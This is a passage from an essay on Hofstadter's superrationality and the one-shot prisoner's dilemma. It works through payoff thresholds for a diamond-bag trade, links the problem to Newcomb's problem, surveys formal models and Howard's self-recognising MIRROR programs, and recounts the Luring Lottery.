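| **Buyer leaves a full bag** | 2 | −1 | 3p − 1 |
| **Buyer leaves an empty bag** | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p |

Leaving a full bag earns more than leaving an empty one if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. If a full bag is worth b to the trader who gets it and c to the one who gives it up, the threshold is (b + c)/(2b). With b = 3 and c = 1, this is two thirds, and it falls towards one half as the diamonds become more valuable compared with the money.

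The match probability has to be high for both of the buyer's choices. Suppose that 95% of dealers leave empty bags, whatever the buyer does. Dealers will then usually match a buyer who leaves an empty bag but rarely match one who leaves a full bag. Her full bag has to be evidence that the dealer's is full too. In the version with b and c, she should leave a full bag only if her chance of finding diamonds when she does exceeds her chance when she leaves an empty one by more than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the difference must be more than one third.

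### Whether a choice can count as evidence

Both calculations are correct, so the dispute is about which one the buyer should act on. Sidney Nagel, one of the twenty friends who received Hofstadter's letter, lost a night's sleep because he wanted to cooperate and could not justify it. He reasoned that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does", treated the other answers as already fixed, and defected.

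Causal decision theory supports Nagel. Under this theory, people should judge an option by its effects. The buyer's bag has no effect on the dealer's, so she should use the same q for both options. Under evidential decision theory, she should judge each option by what she would expect if she learned she had chosen it, which means using p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that each view still has committed defenders.

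Hofstadter argues that the same reasoning produced both choices, so they are not independent, as in his example of the sealed envelopes. He agrees that anyone who thinks they are independent should defect.

The same disagreement arises over Newcomb's problem, which Martin Gardner mentioned when he telephoned Hofstadter with his answer. A player sees a transparent box containing a thousand dollars and an opaque box containing either a million dollars or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

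The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the two puzzles are the same. In the forest, the buyer's money is like the thousand dollars, since she can keep it for certain. The diamonds are like the million, since she may get them too, but nothing she does now can affect whether she does. The remaining difference is that the million depends on a prediction and the diamonds depend on the dealer. Lewis points out that the prediction need not come before the choice, and that nobody has to make one as long as some process indicates what the player will do, such as putting a replica of her in the same position and watching. Another person facing the same choice is also a kind of replica, though usually a poor one.

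A poor replica may be good enough. Lewis's threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The threshold for the bags is the same, with c/b in place of r. With Lewis's sums of money, the threshold is only 50.05%. The buyer needs a much better replica because her money is worth a third as much to her as the diamonds. If the dealer is too unlike her to reach the threshold, both theories recommend an empty bag.

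Lewis himself would defect even if the players were exactly alike and certain to make the same choice. The logician Raymond Smullyan told Hofstadter that he would defect even against his twin or his clone, although he wavered about his mirror image. John Leslie (1991), another philosopher, took the opposite view. He imagined a double in another half of the universe who does whatever he does, so that he could get a bird killed there by throwing a stone at a bird here. He called this "quasi-causing" and considered it as good as real causing for getting things done. That may be true of a perfect double, but the buyer has no guarantee that the dealer will make the same choice.

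Howard attributes an earlier argument from likeness to Rapoport. It appeared in a 1966 book, and the philosopher Lawrence Davis discussed it in a 1977 article. Rapoport did not press the argument strongly and later supported a different solution. The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the argument the "Symmetry Fallacy" in his review of Axelrod's later book, *The Complexity of Cooperation*. In the chapter *Why all the fuss*, Binmore (2015) compares this kind of reasoning to what his mother asked when he was naughty, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He says in the opening section, *Immanuel Kant and my mother*, that his mother was wrong, that Kant was wrong for the same reason, and that the standard analysis of the prisoner's dilemma is trivial. Hofstadter uses almost the same question as Binmore's mother in his September 1983 column to explain what defection is.

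The argument is weakest where it moves from what rational traders will do to which outcomes each may consider. If rational traders always choose alike, one will never cheat while the other deals honestly. But it doesn't follow that the buyer can ignore that outcome while she is still working out which choice is rational. Their likeness gives her good reason to stop hoping for free diamonds, but it gives her a reason to hand over her money only if she already accepts that she should base her choice on what it indicates about the seller's.

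### How alike two strangers are

Scott Buresh, another of Hofstadter's friends, treated his own inclinations as evidence about the other players and still defected. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and concluded that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. He then worked out that a defector in such a group would earn about three times as much as a cooperator. His estimate was accurate, since six people cooperated.

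But Buresh used his likeness to the others only to estimate q. If they were like him, they would have done the same calculation and defected too, so his estimate should have been zero rather than a third. That correction would not have changed his answer, because defecting pays more for any fixed number of cooperators. To reach Hofstadter's conclusion, he would have had to let his estimate depend on his final choice.

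Suppose the buyer has no idea what share of people would leave a full bag, and considers every share from none to all equally likely. If she counts herself as one person picked at random, Laplace's rule of succession gives a two-thirds chance that the next person will choose as she does. This equals the threshold when b = 3 and c = 1, and is slightly less than the 5/7 she needs with Hofstadter's points.

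Her choice is this informative only because she knows so little. If she had already seen that 6 of Hofstadter's 20 friends cooperated, and took them as a guide to the dealer, her chance of finding a full bag under the same rule would be 8/23 if she left one and 7/23 if she didn't. The difference is about 4 percentage points, far below the one third she needs. So a general tendency both traders share is not enough, and she needs a reason to think this particular dealer's reasoning will follow hers.

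The players' reasoning need not be good, because the calculation with p depends only on whether they match. Davis considers players who are alike because both are rational, but Lewis notes that they could also be alike because they are prone to the same irrationality.

People seem to judge strangers by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes in which players could refuse to take part. Those who played because they expected cooperation seem to have based that expectation on their own inclination to cooperate, not on any ability to read the other player. The encyclopedia also reports that real twins cooperate more often than strangers, though apparently not because they follow the argument from likeness. They may care more about each other, which would change the payoffs.

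### What the formal versions assume

According to Tohmé and Viglizzo's *Superrational types* (2018), a superrational player must be certain that every other player is of the same type as she is, where a player's type includes all of that player's beliefs about the others. She must also be certain that they will all take the same action, one that is best for everyone if everyone takes it. In the forest, that action is leaving a full bag.

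These beliefs alone give her no reason to leave a full bag. If she is certain of finding diamonds, she can earn 4 points by leaving an empty bag and only 2 by leaving a full one. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore add a rule that a superrational player takes the action she expects from the others, even if another action would earn her more points. With this rule both traders leave full bags, but a defender of the dominance argument would reject the rule.

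Tohmé and Viglizzo analyze only symmetric games, in which the players could change places without altering the problem. Hofstadter's exchange is symmetric even though the goods differ, because both traders have the same payoffs. But the payoffs could easily differ. Suppose the buyer still has b = 3 and c = 1, while the dealer values the money at 3 and his diamonds at 2. The buyer's threshold is then two thirds and the dealer's is five sixths. If each expected the other to match with probability 3/4, the buyer would leave a full bag and the dealer would leave an empty one. Two people reasoning in the same way would then make different choices, so neither could go on expecting a match. Both leave full bags only when p is above five sixths.

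Ghislain Fourny's *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (2017) defines a "Hofstadter equilibrium" as the best outcome in which everyone makes the same move. His *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends the idea to asymmetric games. He assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly, and that both would remain true if they chose differently. If the buyer had decided to cheat, the dealer would have foreseen it and chosen accordingly, although the buyer's decision would not have caused the dealer's. Fourny also rules out random choices and ties between payoffs.

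He strikes out any outcome that gives a player less than that player could guarantee, then repeats the process with the outcomes that remain. In the unequal trade, either trader can guarantee 0 points by leaving an empty bag. This eliminates both outcomes in which one trader cheats the other, because the victim would get less than 0. The traders must now either both leave full bags or both leave empty ones, so a full bag guarantees each of them more than 0, which eliminates the exchange of empty bags. In some games no outcome survives this process, but in the bag exchange the trade of two full bags does.

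Fourny notes that his assumptions need not be true as long as the players believe them. This makes the theory easier to apply to real people, but a buyer who wrongly believes that the dealer can foresee her choice may still pay for an empty bag.

Howard avoids assumptions about rationality by replacing the players with computer programs that can read each other's instructions. A program that simulated its opponent might never finish, because the opponent could also be simulating it. Howard's MIRROR program compares texts instead. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. To check for a match, it contains a quoted copy of its own instructions and tests whether the other program consists of those instructions followed by the same quotation.

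Howard imagines a tournament between five MIRROR programs and five that always defect, in which each program plays every other once. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each defector earns 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR program earns 2 points against each of the other four MIRROR programs and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

A few extra spaces in one program's text would stop it and the others from recognising each other. Howard suggests comparing only the parts that choose a move in the prisoner's dilemma, so that programs could cooperate even if they differed in other ways. He credits the idea of players who recognise each other's types to Binmore, and his argument does not conflict with Binmore's criticism, because if someone rewrote one MIRROR program so that it always defected, the others would read the change and defect against it.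 The buyer, however, can change her mind on the way to the forest without the dealer knowing, so her change of mind does not affect what he does.

### The Luring Lottery

Hofstadter also tested his readers, most of whom were strangers to one another. The June column opens with a puzzle he calls the Platonia dilemma, in which a fictional oil trillionaire offers twenty rational thinkers a billion-dollar prize. Each may send a telegram containing only their name. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins the money. Otherwise nobody gets anything.

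In Hofstadter's solution, each of the twenty players rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only if a particular side comes up. If each sends with probability s, the chance of exactly one telegram is 20s(1 − s)¹⁹, which is highest when s is 1/20. Someone then wins about 38% of the time, and each player's chance is just under 2%. A player whose roll fails may be tempted to send a telegram anyway, but Hofstadter says that anyone who does so never really decided to follow the die.

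The column ends by announcing a real competition, the Luring Lottery. Anyone could send in a postcard with a positive whole number, which counted as that many entries. The prize was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries. Hofstadter estimated that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully enough to consider the problem seriously. He calculated that they would do best if each had a 1 in 6,667 chance of sending a single entry. The average prize would then have been nearly $520,000, even with a 22% chance that nobody entered.

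Hofstadter received over 2,000 postcards and letters. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, 33 for a million and 14 for a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros, where a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Other readers defined numbers so large that he doubted anyone could tell which was the largest. The prize was practically zero. The 1,133 single entries alone would have reduced it to about $883, and he refused to call their senders cooperators. He thought the real cooperators were the readers who had rolled a die and lost, a few of whom wrote to tell him that they had.

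The lottery is poor evidence of how many people reason superrationally, because most of those who did would have sent no entry. A single reader who submitted a googolplex of entries would also have reduced the prize to almost nothing, even if every other reader had rolled a die to decide whether to enter.

The lottery is not a bag exchange either. Thousands of people compete for one prize, and each can enter any number of times, so there are more than two players and more than two moves. It also has no dominance argument, because the best number of entries depends on how many the others send. If everyone else's entries add up to M, a reader who enters n times has a chance of n/(n + M) of winning $1,000,000/(n + M). Her average winnings are highest when n equals M. Against 2,000 other entries, she would win $125 on average by entering 2,000 times, about $1 by entering a million times and practically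 nothing by entering a googolplex times. The readers who sent enormous numbers were therefore not following the buyer's reasoning. As Hofstadter suspected, many probably just wanted to come first.

### A belief that supports itself

In the book's postscript to the September column, Hofstadter says he is disturbed that clear-headed friends can think through his argument, grant that it has some validity and still reject it. He wonders whether his faith in it is like believing the sentence "This sentence is true", which can be taken as either true or false without contradiction. He also suggests that one-shot dilemmas may be undecidable in the logic people have developed so far, and that people may need a new axiom to settle them.

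The comparison fits the bags well. If both traders believe it is rational to leave full bags, or both believe it is rational to leave empty ones, each finds the kind of bag they expected and has no reason to doubt their reasoning. Hofstadter points out that, unlike beliefs about the sentence, these beliefs matter a great deal. A buyer who accepts his argument does well only if the dealer accepts it too, and in the story she has no way of knowing whether the dealer does.
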